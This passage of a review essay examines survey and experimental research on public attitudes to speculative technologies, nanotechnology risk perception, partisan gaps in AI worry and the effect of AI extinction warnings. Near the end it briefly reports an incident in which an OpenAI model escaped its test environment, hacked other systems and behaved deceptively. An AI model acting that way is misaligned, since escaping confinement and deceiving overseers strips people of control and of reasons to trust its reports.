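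People may even feel some responsibility for uploaded minds. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) asked Americans how much moral concern they should show for 11 kinds of AI and robot. Exact digital copies of human brains ranked highest, averaging 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and video game characters ranked lowest, at 2.5.

### Brain implants

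Brain implants are closer to reality than mind uploading, and people's reactions to them depend heavily on what they are for. *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments on implants that affect memory, intelligence or emotional stability. People generally approved of implants that treated an ailment, and even of ones that raised a person to the best level humans reach. They were more opposed to implants that took someone beyond that level. As with uploading, people more prone to sexual disgust tended to disapprove, and those with more exposure to science fiction tended to approve.

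National surveys also found wariness. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022), a Pew Research Center report, describes a survey of 10,260 American adults, some of whom were randomly assigned questions about enhancement. When asked about brain chips that would let people process information far faster, 56% said widespread use would be bad for society, 13% said it would be good, and most of the rest were unsure. Most (63%) said the chips amounted to meddling with nature, and 78% would not want one. *Americans worried about using gene editing, brain chip implants and synthetic blood* (2016) describes an earlier Pew survey of more than 4,700 adults, who were also more concerned than excited about such technologies.

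But when Rainie and colleagues asked about faster and more accurate thinking without saying how people would get it, 47% were excited. The two questions also differ in that one is about a person's own feelings and the other is about society, but the contrast suggests that many people like the goal and dislike the surgery or having a machine in their heads. About six in ten said chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 53% said the same if the chips did not require surgery. Lack of control is a main component of dread in Slovic's account, so dread could explain these answers as well as disgust could.

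### Much longer lives

Attitudes to living much longer also change with the question. In a 2013 telephone survey of 2,012 Americans, described in Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond*, 56% said they would not want treatments that let people live to at least 120. 51% thought the treatments would be bad for society, and 41% thought they would be good. Pew deliberately didn't specify how healthy people would be at that age, so some respondents may have pictured decades in a nursing home. In the survey by Rainie and colleagues eight years later, 41% were excited about slowing ageing so that the average person lived decades longer, 29% were concerned, and most of the rest were equally excited and concerned. Opinion may have changed, but the new wording could also account for the difference.

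More than half of the people in the 2013 survey had never heard of the idea before the interviewer raised it. Those who had heard at least a little about it were evenly divided, while those who hadn't were more negative. Objections were often practical. Two-thirds of respondents thought longer lives would strain natural resources, and the same share expected only the rich to get the treatments. Belief in God and attendance at services had little or no relation to people's answers. Among the American participants in the first uploading study, however, more religious people disapproved more. Longer lives may not threaten religious ideas the way moving a mind into a machine does.

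Most people also misjudged everyone else. Although 56% would refuse the treatments, 68% thought that most other people would accept them.

### Freezing the dead

With cryonics, people who misjudged others erred in the opposite direction, by overestimating opposition. Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021), in *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation*, surveyed 1,478 American internet users. Of these, 14% believed most people wanted the practice to be illegal, but only 4% wanted that themselves. If many people privately tolerate an idea but assume others despise it, the idea can keep a worse reputation than its critics alone would give it.

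In the same survey, 20% were interested in signing up, and another 6% said they intended to be frozen. Six percent of American adults is about 15 million people, but only about 3,100 living people had made arrangements. Most of those who said they intended to be frozen had done nothing about it, and nearly half of the whole sample had never thought about signing up. Many of these answers were probably non-attitudes, given on the spot by people who had no real opinion.

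The sample and the question also favoured cryonics. Gillett and colleagues worked for a foundation that promotes it, and they recruited people through advertisements that mentioned "brain freezing" and offered a chance to win a prize. Participants first read a description of cryonics as "an experimental practice of emergency medicine".

*Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 249 adults, matched to the Swiss population by age and sex, using a nearly identical description. The researchers also work for cryonics organisations. About 20% of respondents were interested or had signed up, close to the 22% who were open to the idea in a 2014 German survey. The paper describes 83.5% as not supporting a ban, but more than half of those people neither agreed nor disagreed with one. Only 16% thought there was a good chance that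 cryonics would work.

The evidence is mixed for some writers' view that fear of death draws people to such technologies. In the Swiss survey, people who feared death were slightly more open to cryonics, and one of the Finnish studies found a similar link for uploading. The larger American survey found no such link. In that survey, the people who found cryonics exciting were those who wanted to see what the future would be like.

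### What stories do to beliefs

People often first learn about speculative technologies from stories. Half of the Americans in the cryonics survey had learned of cryonics from films, and only 6% from a provider's website. Science fiction fans are also more favourable to several of these technologies. Brooks, Rehbein and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,840 fans and students for *Don't be too proud of this technological terror you've constructed* and found that support for transhumanism was highest among men, *Star Wars* fans and furries (fans of animal characters with human traits).

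None of this proves that stories change minds, because people who already like the idea of uploading may seek out novels about it. The studies by Laakasuo and colleagues can't rule that out. To find out, researchers have to decide at random who gets the story.

*Science Fiction Reduces the Eeriness of Android Robots* (Martina Mara and Markus Appel, 2015) tested whether fiction changes how people react to a humanlike robot. Before meeting the robot, some of the 75 participants read a short story about it, some read a factual leaflet, and the rest read nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie than the other two groups did. The experiment was small, used only one robot and one friendly story, and measured how people felt in the robot's presence rather than whether they believed robots are dangerous.

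In a 2018 survey experiment, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied how frightening stories relate to opinions of "killer robots", weapons that choose their own targets. People who had seen more films about dangerous armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. Reminding people of the films before asking their opinion did not change the average response, but it did affect some people, mainly those who had watched many of the films.

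The best estimate of how much stories change beliefs comes from research on other subjects. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled dozens of experiments in 2016 and found an average correlation of about 0.17 between reading or watching a story and holding the belief it favoured, and about 0.19 for attitudes. A correlation of 0.17 means that the average person who got the story held the belief more strongly than about 63% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. This is a small effect from one story, usually measured soon afterwards. A lifetime of robot films might have a larger effect, or later films might cancel out earlier ones.

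### Easy to picture and easy to laugh at

A famous film can make an abstract danger easy to picture. Most people can imagine the metal skeleton with a gun from *The Terminator* far more easily than an AI that pursues a badly chosen goal. By Sherman's reasoning, that picture should make dangerous AI seem more likely. But everyone knows the film is fiction, so someone who hears a warning about AI and thinks of the film may conclude that the speaker has confused it with real life. Scientists can encourage that conclusion by calling a warning science fiction.

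A study of a climate film provides the closest evidence that fiction can increase worry about a risk while making its extreme outcomes seem less likely. In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming brings on an ice age within days. Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British viewers before and after they saw it. Afterwards, the viewers were more worried about climate change but thought it was less likely to cause extreme events. Perhaps the film's absurd timetable made all such events seem like fiction. However, the study had no comparison group that watched a different film, and climate change, unlike speculative technology risks, already had a large body of scientific evidence behind it.

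Extinction by robots decades from now might be especially easy to joke about because it is both very serious and remote. Peter McGraw and colleagues found in 2012 that people see more humour in a serious misfortune when it is remote, and more in a trivial one when it is close. Participants expected being hit by a car to be funnier if it had happened five years ago than yesterday.

Film images of AI may make its dangers easier to imagine while also making people who warn about them harder to take seriously, but this is still a conjecture. Researchers have tested many messages about AI, though apparently no published experiment isolates the effect of such images. To test it, researchers could give everyone the same written warning and randomly add a still from a robot film, a plain photograph of a data centre, or no picture. They would then need to ask separately how easily people could imagine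 the danger, how likely they thought it was, and whether they took the author seriously. If they asked only one question about concern, the two effects could cancel out and the picture would seem to have made no difference.

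## How values, party and trusted speakers divide opinion

In surveys from the 2000s, Americans who had heard of nanotechnology liked it better than those who had not. Many people concluded that support would grow as the public learned more, which researchers call the familiarity hypothesis. If it is true, scientists who want public support only need to spread accurate information.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues at Yale's Cultural Cognition Project doubted it. They suspected that people who already liked new technology were more likely to read about nanotechnology, and that people with different values would interpret the same facts differently.

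### Why values might matter

In 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that a group's idea of a good society shapes which dangers it worries about. Kahan and colleagues developed this into a psychological theory of cultural cognition, the tendency to judge a risk in line with the values of one's group.

Researchers measure values on two scales. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and includes questions such as whether society would be better off if wealth were more equal. The other runs from individualism to communitarianism and includes statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives". Individualists admire commerce, and accepting that an industry is dangerous would give them a reason to restrict it. Hierarchs tend to hear warnings about industry as attacks on the people in charge. Egalitarians and communitarians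 associate industry with inequality and selfishness, so they find the same warnings easier to believe. Kahan (2010), in *Fixing the Communications Failure*, adds that people also have a social motive, because accepting a claim that their friends reject may damage those friendships.

### Testing the familiarity hypothesis

*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) describes an online experiment conducted in December 2006 with about 1,860 Americans. About 1,500 of them read only a short definition of nanotechnology. Another 350 or so also read one paragraph on its possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and better treatments for disease, and one on its possible risks, such as particles that are harmful to breathe and invisible monitoring devices. Neither paragraph mentioned self-replicating machines. Everyone then said whether the benefits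 or the risks would be greater, and whether by a little or a lot.

The team compared separate groups because people who answer the same question before and after reading something may change their answer just to seem open-minded.

On a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks), the average was 2.66 without the information and 2.65 with it. But opinions changed in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. The percentages below come from an earlier account of the same experiment, *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues.

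| Values | Saw more benefit than risk, without information | Average score without information | Average score with information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 54% | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 53% | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 47% | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 54% | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The theory predicts the sharpest conflict between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians. The two groups held much the same views without the information, but with it hierarchical individualists became more favourable and egalitarian communitarians less favourable.

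Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* gives figures from the published version that show a much larger split. Without information, 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians saw more benefit than risk. With information, 86% of hierarchical individualists did, compared with 23% of egalitarian communitarians. The 61% matches the raw answers if people who took no side are excluded. But all these percentages are estimates from a statistical model, and the gap of 63 percentage points is hard to reconcile with average scores only a quarter of a point apart. The estimates are presumably for people with much stronger values than the typical member of each group.

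The evidence is also weaker than the headline figures suggest. The 350 people who read the information fell into four value groups, averaging fewer than 90 people each. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a difference in the predicted direction to count as significant. Republicans and Democrats also moved apart, but the p-value was 0.11, above the usual threshold for significance. Kahan and colleagues wrote that this effect was 89% likely to be real. That misreads the p-value, which means that chance alone would produce a split at least this large in about 11% of such experiments.

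### Why the polls had misled people

*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) reports no support for the familiarity hypothesis, the idea that learning about nanotechnology makes people like it. If that were true, those who had known little should have become more favourable after reading the two paragraphs, but their average barely changed, from 2.51 to 2.50.

Yet the old correlation appeared again among people who had read only the definition. Of those who had already heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology, 81% saw more benefit than risk, compared with 47% of the rest. Braman and colleagues found that the well-informed were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage. Reading about nanotechnology would not explain their views on guns, so some third factor had probably made them less worried about risks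 in general and also more likely to read about nanotechnology.

People with individualistic values were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology, as were men, white people and the highly educated. The researchers estimated that a white man with a doctorate and fairly individualistic values had a 63% chance of knowing at least something about it. For an African American who was average in other respects, the chance was 10%. The early polls had therefore asked an unusual group what it thought, and commentators had assumed that everyone else would come to agree. In its summary, the Cultural Cognition Project wrote that these commentators were "confusing cause and effect".

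The experiment does not rule out every version of the familiarity hypothesis. Its two paragraphs take a minute to read, but people become familiar with a technology over years. The text was also balanced, while most early news coverage of nanotechnology was favourable. Years of favourable coverage could still raise support, but that would be evidence that one-sided news persuades people, not that they become supportive once they know the facts.

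### The same arguments from different speakers

Most people learn about a new technology from someone whose side they can usually guess. In the summer of 2007, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues tested how much this matters in a study of about 1,600 Americans, 92% of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology (*Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, 2008).

A quarter of the participants read only a definition of nanotechnology. Another quarter read two opposing arguments, one for suspending its development until scientists knew more about the risks, and one for continuing development while scientists studied them. The other half read the same arguments, each under a photograph of an invented policy expert from a major university. A list of each expert's books showed his values. One had written "The War on American Manhood", and another had written "Three Social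 Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia".

When an egalitarian expert argued for suspending nanotechnology development and a hierarchical expert argued for continuing it, egalitarian and hierarchical readers disagreed more than they had without named speakers. When the experts switched sides, the split reversed, and egalitarians viewed nanotechnology more favourably than hierarchs did. When readers were equally likely to see either kind of expert on either side, the gap nearly disappeared.

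The results for individualists and communitarians were similar but weaker. The same team ran another experiment on opinions about vaccinating schoolgirls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer. Unexpected speakers again brought opposing groups closer together.

Kahan and colleagues concluded that people rely more on experts who share their values than on their own reading of the arguments. That seems right for a subject most readers had never thought about, though the book titles made the experts' values far more obvious than they usually are. The researchers also doubted that speakers would switch sides so completely outside a laboratory.

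### Objections and mixed results

The second experiment also tested whether the first result replicated, which it did only partly. Without named speakers, the arguments still widened the gap between individualists and communitarians. But the gap between hierarchs and egalitarians grew by only 0.06 on a six-point scale, which was not statistically significant, and the gap between liberals and conservatives did not grow at all. In the first experiment, liberals and conservatives had swapped positions after reading the information.

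In a third study, presenting nanotechnology as a profitable way to clean up the environment did not reduce the division over it, Kahan and Rejeski (2009) report in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*. The team had expected the combination of commerce and environmental protection to appeal to people on all sides. Telling people that nanotechnology could protect them from arsenic in groundwater or from biological weapons made them think nanotechnology itself was riskier, perhaps because they were now anxious. Kahan and Rejeski also warned that nanotechnology was poised to become as divisive as nuclear power, an outcome they called avoidable, but no public conflict on that scale followed.

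Another objection is that the theory of cultural cognition does not predict which side will be afraid. Hierarchical individualists saw less risk than egalitarian communitarians in nanotechnology, but more in the HPV vaccine, because hierarchs associated it with premarital sex and individualists disliked a government programme. Kahan accepts that what a technology comes to stand for depends on history, and argues that the theory only has to predict that people with opposing values will end up on opposing sides. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves the theory much better at explaining disputes afterwards than at forecasting them.

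Many of the scales' statements, on regulation, discrimination and the distribution of wealth, could appear in a questionnaire on party politics, so it is hard to tell cultural values from ordinary ideology. Douglas herself complained that the measures had an American feel. Sjöberg had found that an older set of questions did not work well when translated. Kahan suspects that the newer ones would also perform poorly abroad, and replies that researchers should write different questions for each society. Until they do, the evidence is mainly about Americans.

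People may also disagree because they start with different background beliefs. Someone who believes, from past scandals, that companies hide the harm their products do has reason to take a paragraph about possible dangers more seriously than someone who thinks regulators usually catch such problems. The two can draw opposite conclusions from the same text without either protecting an identity. Kahan and colleagues measured people's values but did not ask whether they thought companies were honest, so their experiments cannot distinguish motivated reasoning from different background beliefs.

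### Liberals, conservatives and AI

In 2023, similar shares of American liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were concerned that AI might end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives.

Deep values could explain the gap. Egalitarians may be quicker to believe that a huge industry is dangerous, and AI had become one. In a YouGov survey from February and March 2026, 70% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on economic inequality, and 75% and 39% about its effect on the environment. But Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about its effect on moral values, by 75% to 63%. A supporter of the values explanation could have cited that figure if conservatives had become the more frightened group.

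Values alone also cannot explain why the gap opened when it did, because people's basic values change slowly and big companies already dominated AI in 2023. Kahan's theory could explain the timing if people had learned more about AI by 2026 and interpreted what they learned through their values, as in the nanotechnology experiment. But the opposing groups in that experiment moved in opposite directions, whereas only liberals have changed their views on AI. Perhaps alarming news raised everyone's concern and conservatives' values then lowered theirs again, but two surveys three years apart cannot show that.

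The other explanation is elite cues, which are signals from politicians, experts or other prominent figures that people use to decide what to think. In the poll about the invented Public Affairs Act, Obama's name was enough to divide Republicans from Democrats. If figures trusted by liberals began to warn about AI while those trusted by conservatives disagreed or said little, concern would rise among liberals and stay level among conservatives. That matches the pattern, but the match is so far the only evidence that elite cues caused it. To support this explanation, researchers would need to show who said what, and that opinion moved afterwards.

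Several observations could help to separate the two explanations:

- **Timing.** Monthly polls would show whether the gap widened soon after well-known politicians took sides, as elite cues predict, or gradually as people learned more about AI.
- **Differences within a party.** If values matter most, egalitarian Democrats should be more worried than other Democrats who follow the same politicians. If cues matter most, party should predict concern better than the value scales do, especially among people who follow politics closely.
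- **Unexpected speakers.** Researchers could attribute the same warning about AI to a conservative or a liberal politician at random. If conservatives became worried when a conservative gave the warning, cues would be the better explanation. If they resisted it whoever was speaking, values would be.

The speaker would probably matter more, judging by the evidence from nanotechnology. But people have heard far more about AI than Kahan's participants had heard about nanotechnology, and views they have held for years may be harder to change.

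Both explanations may be incomplete. Some people who called themselves moderate in 2023 may call themselves liberal now, which could change the figures without anyone changing their mind about AI. Only repeated interviews with the same people would settle that. Liberals may also worry more about powerful technology when they distrust the government in charge of it. In the February and March survey, with a Republican president in office, 50% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly. If this distrust drives the gap in worry, that gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

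### Warnings from leaders whom few people trust

Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from the people who build it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Yet Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (29% had "not so much" and 45% had none). Another 21% trusted them somewhat, and 3% trusted them a lot. A majority this large must include many people from both parties.

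Distrust of such speakers has clearly not stopped most people from worrying, since nearly three-quarters of the people in the Quinnipiac poll were also concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Kahan's second experiment might suggest a different outcome, in which the speakers do their cause more harm than good, because people tended to reject the views of experts whose values they disliked.

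One reason may be that the warning seems to go against the speaker's interests. People expect a chemical company to say its factory is safe, but if the head of the company says the factory could kill everyone in town, even people who dislike him may take notice. On this reasoning, distrusted leaders would find it easier to alarm the public than to reassure it. Some listeners, though, see a selfish motive in the warnings too, because a product that could end the world sounds very powerful and strict rules could keep smaller competitors out. These listeners could dismiss the warning as advertising.

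Distrust can also cause worry by itself. A person who knows nothing about how an AI system could escape control may still be afraid because the people in charge of it seem reckless or greedy. Distrust would also explain why 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. People who believe a warning but distrust the person giving it have good reason to want someone else to check the work.

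The trust question cannot show which of these reactions is most common, because it does not separate honesty from competence or good intentions. Someone who thinks an AI executive is honest about the danger but too careless to prevent it has a reason to take the warning more seriously, while someone who thinks the executive is lying has a reason to ignore it. Pollsters could ask separately whether people think the executives are sincere and whether they trust them to prevent the danger.

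## What changes when people hear arguments about AI catastrophe

People who warn about AI catastrophe and their critics usually assume that the warnings change public opinion. Campaigners hope the warnings will make people take the danger seriously, while some critics worry that people who fear extinction will stop caring about the harm AI already does. Researchers and campaigners have tested both ideas by having people read headlines or articles, or listen to an hour of live argument, and questioning them immediately afterwards.

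### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In a June 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public debate about risk, quotes and disputes the editorial. Critics who argue this think attention is limited, so the more people worry about extinction, the less they will worry about biased software, misinformation or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the distraction hypothesis.

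The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about harms that AI causes now, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

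In the first experiment, people rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed different judgments. In the second experiment, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. In the third, they asked all three questions.

The extinction headlines made an AI catastrophe seem more plausible. Ratings of AI's ability to cause one rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale in the third experiment, and ratings on it rose by 0.31 points. That increase is about half as large relative to the scale, and it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

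In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, whereas concern about those harms should have fallen if the distraction hypothesis were right. One result in the second experiment supported the critics. The extinction group thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, though this narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, and the margin of error includes a drop of about 0.2 points but not one as large as 0.42.

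The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. Overall, people in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe, and reading a few headlines about extinction did not change that order.

### Attention, newspaper space and money

In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes described the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

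The caution is justified, because the experiments measured what individuals thought. A survey respondent can give high ratings to both extinction and biased software, but an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed research budget has to choose between them. Many critics were worried about such choices. The British House of Lords, for example, said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

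The evidence about institutions is thinner and mixed. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 concentrated on the most extreme risks, but President Biden's executive order on AI, signed the same week, also covered discrimination, privacy and jobs. Neither example shows what officials would have done if nobody had warned about extinction. The Zurich experiments are good evidence against the distraction claim as it applies to individual opinion, but they don't settle whether such warnings take newspaper space and research money away from other AI risks.

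### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, an audience at Harvard University heard a much fuller argument than five headlines can convey. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that warns about advanced AI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that chatbots learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

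*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys that 89 of about 180 attendees completed both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the paper uses the midpoint of each, so the next possible median above 50% was 70%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

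Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. Kestin and Soares calculate that this split is 3,734 times more likely if the true rate of upward moves is 29 in 35 than if moves up and down are equally likely. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation cannot show what caused the change.

People who had heard little about the subject moved most:

| Prior exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
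|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' larger shift can't be explained by their having more room to change their estimates. The pattern fits Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers, in which people average the few reasons that come to mind, so a new reason makes a bigger difference to someone who has only two or three.

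Experiments on other topics found something similar. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), randomly chosen Americans spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI system about how a distant problem might affect their own lives. In one study, the story began with a 14-month wait to see a specialist, caused by cuts to medical training. Among people who knew little about science funding, those who wrote the story became more supportive of it than those who read a ready-made story, by about a third of a standard deviation. Among people who knew more, the two groups hardly differed. A second study, on cyberattacks against satellites, found larger changes in opinion overall, but a less clear gap between people who knew little about the topic and those who knew more.

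The ten self-described experts at Harvard are too few to support any conclusion. Only two changed their answer, both downward, which would happen a quarter of the time if each was equally likely to move either way. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found the point about human writing more persuasive than other people did, but nobody asked the experts whether this was so.

### What the Harvard study cannot show

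The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement.

The study also had no control group randomly assigned to a different talk, so Kestin and Soares cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a sympathetic room or answering the same question twice. People may also feel they ought to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll. Soares gave the talk and also co-wrote the paper on whether it had persuaded people.

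Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, though not the last. They also take it as a good sign that people, especially newcomers, became more confident, and describe this as consistent with people updating their beliefs. But people can become more confident after hearing a bad argument, so greater confidence is weak evidence that they weighed the case well.

*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, a larger study by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, reports ten surveys of 50 people each, American or Dutch. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, then read an article or watched a video about the danger and estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. This study also had no control group. When counting how many people it had influenced,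 the group combined those whose estimates fell with those whose estimates did not change, so the count could not show whether a message had backfired.

### When people also hear the other side

Outside surveys, people who hear a warning about AI will often hear someone dismiss it too, and researchers have hardly studied the effect of hearing both. The best evidence comes from *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a self-described "scrappy" project by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group ran four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power, read one short argument, and estimated it again.

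In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. This confused the researchers, because many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counterarguments and polled 500 people, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The counterarguments probably explain the difference, but the researchers did not assign them at random, and the first poll was small.

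AI Impacts also included an argument unrelated to danger, which said that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It had the same introduction about threats to humanity as the others. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, so many of them cannot have been following the reasoning closely. But it was also among the worst at raising estimates, so people did not treat it exactly like a real warning. Participants also changed their answers more often when they used a slider, perhaps because they couldn't remember where they had first put it. In a study with no control group, such accidental changes can look like changes of mind.

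A formal debate in June 2023 had an outcome similar to that of the first AI Impacts poll, but milder. In the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark at the start. LeCun and Mitchell won by gaining 4% of the vote, the blog Global Nerdy reports. Most of the audience still believed in the threat at the end. Because the side that gains votes wins, people could help their side by pretending to be undecided or opposed in the first vote.

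Specialists may be harder to move in either direction. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in AI and randomly assigned them one of four readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, including one about whether people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly. Their views shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

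Field suggests that experts' worldviews are too settled for one article to change. That may be right, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety research tended to worry less, and suggests that some doubt about the risks comes from not having read it. But people who are already worried also have more reason to read that research.

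### Which warnings people find most compelling

Campaigners also want to know which message to use, and this has led some of them to talk less about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which were most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

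Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had so few messages that one bad one could greatly lower its score. Mental health scored poorly mainly because people disliked a message in which someone said an AI therapist had made them doubt what was real.

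The method measures which messages people prefer, not whether any message changed their minds or led them to act. One of the six themes has to rank last even if all of them are persuasive. The result is compatible with the Zurich experiments, because a headline can make extinction seem more plausible to someone who would still rather sign a petition about jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who want more regulation of AI and worry about extinction themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. But their conclusions go well beyond what the test supports. They argue that warnings about extinction fail because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They say campaigners should therefore talk about jobs and children, and use the resulting pressure to win laws that would also guard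 against catastrophe.

The test examined none of these explanations, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that nobody has shown them at work in the case of AI. One of their examples also counts against the first. They cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in mobilising the public, although few subjects remind people of death more strongly. They argue that many viewers had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War and could relate the film to that experience. That is plausible, but it means that the obstacle was unfamiliarity rather than fear of death.

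A recent event can make a danger feel less remote. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which Americans used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. In July 2026 the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August the firm had replaced these warnings with an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious reports that the change made catastrophe seem much more plausible to participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident.

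This evidence is only suggestive, because the report gives no figures and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. The firm also tested an optimistic script and found that people disbelieved many of its claims. But it calls that script's arguments weak, so the test is limited evidence of how people would respond to a good opponent.

AI Impacts also found that, of the eleven arguments it tested, the one from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. A reader of the results suggested this was because the argument mentioned a 5% chance of extinction. The average participant had already given 24%, so some people may have lowered their estimates to match the experts.

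### How far opinions move, and for how long

The studies that measured views of catastrophe differ in who took part and in what the researchers compared them with:

| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Change straight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people online | Read nothing | Up about a quarter of a point out of five |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk | None | Average estimate up 6 points |
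| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 people online | None | Average estimate up 7 points |
| AI Impacts, arguments only | 500 people online | Read about music | Average estimate up 1.3 points |
| AI Impacts, with counterarguments | 40 people online | None | 21 moved down, 7 up |
| Field | 111 AI specialists | Read an AI article that did not mention extinction | No clear change |

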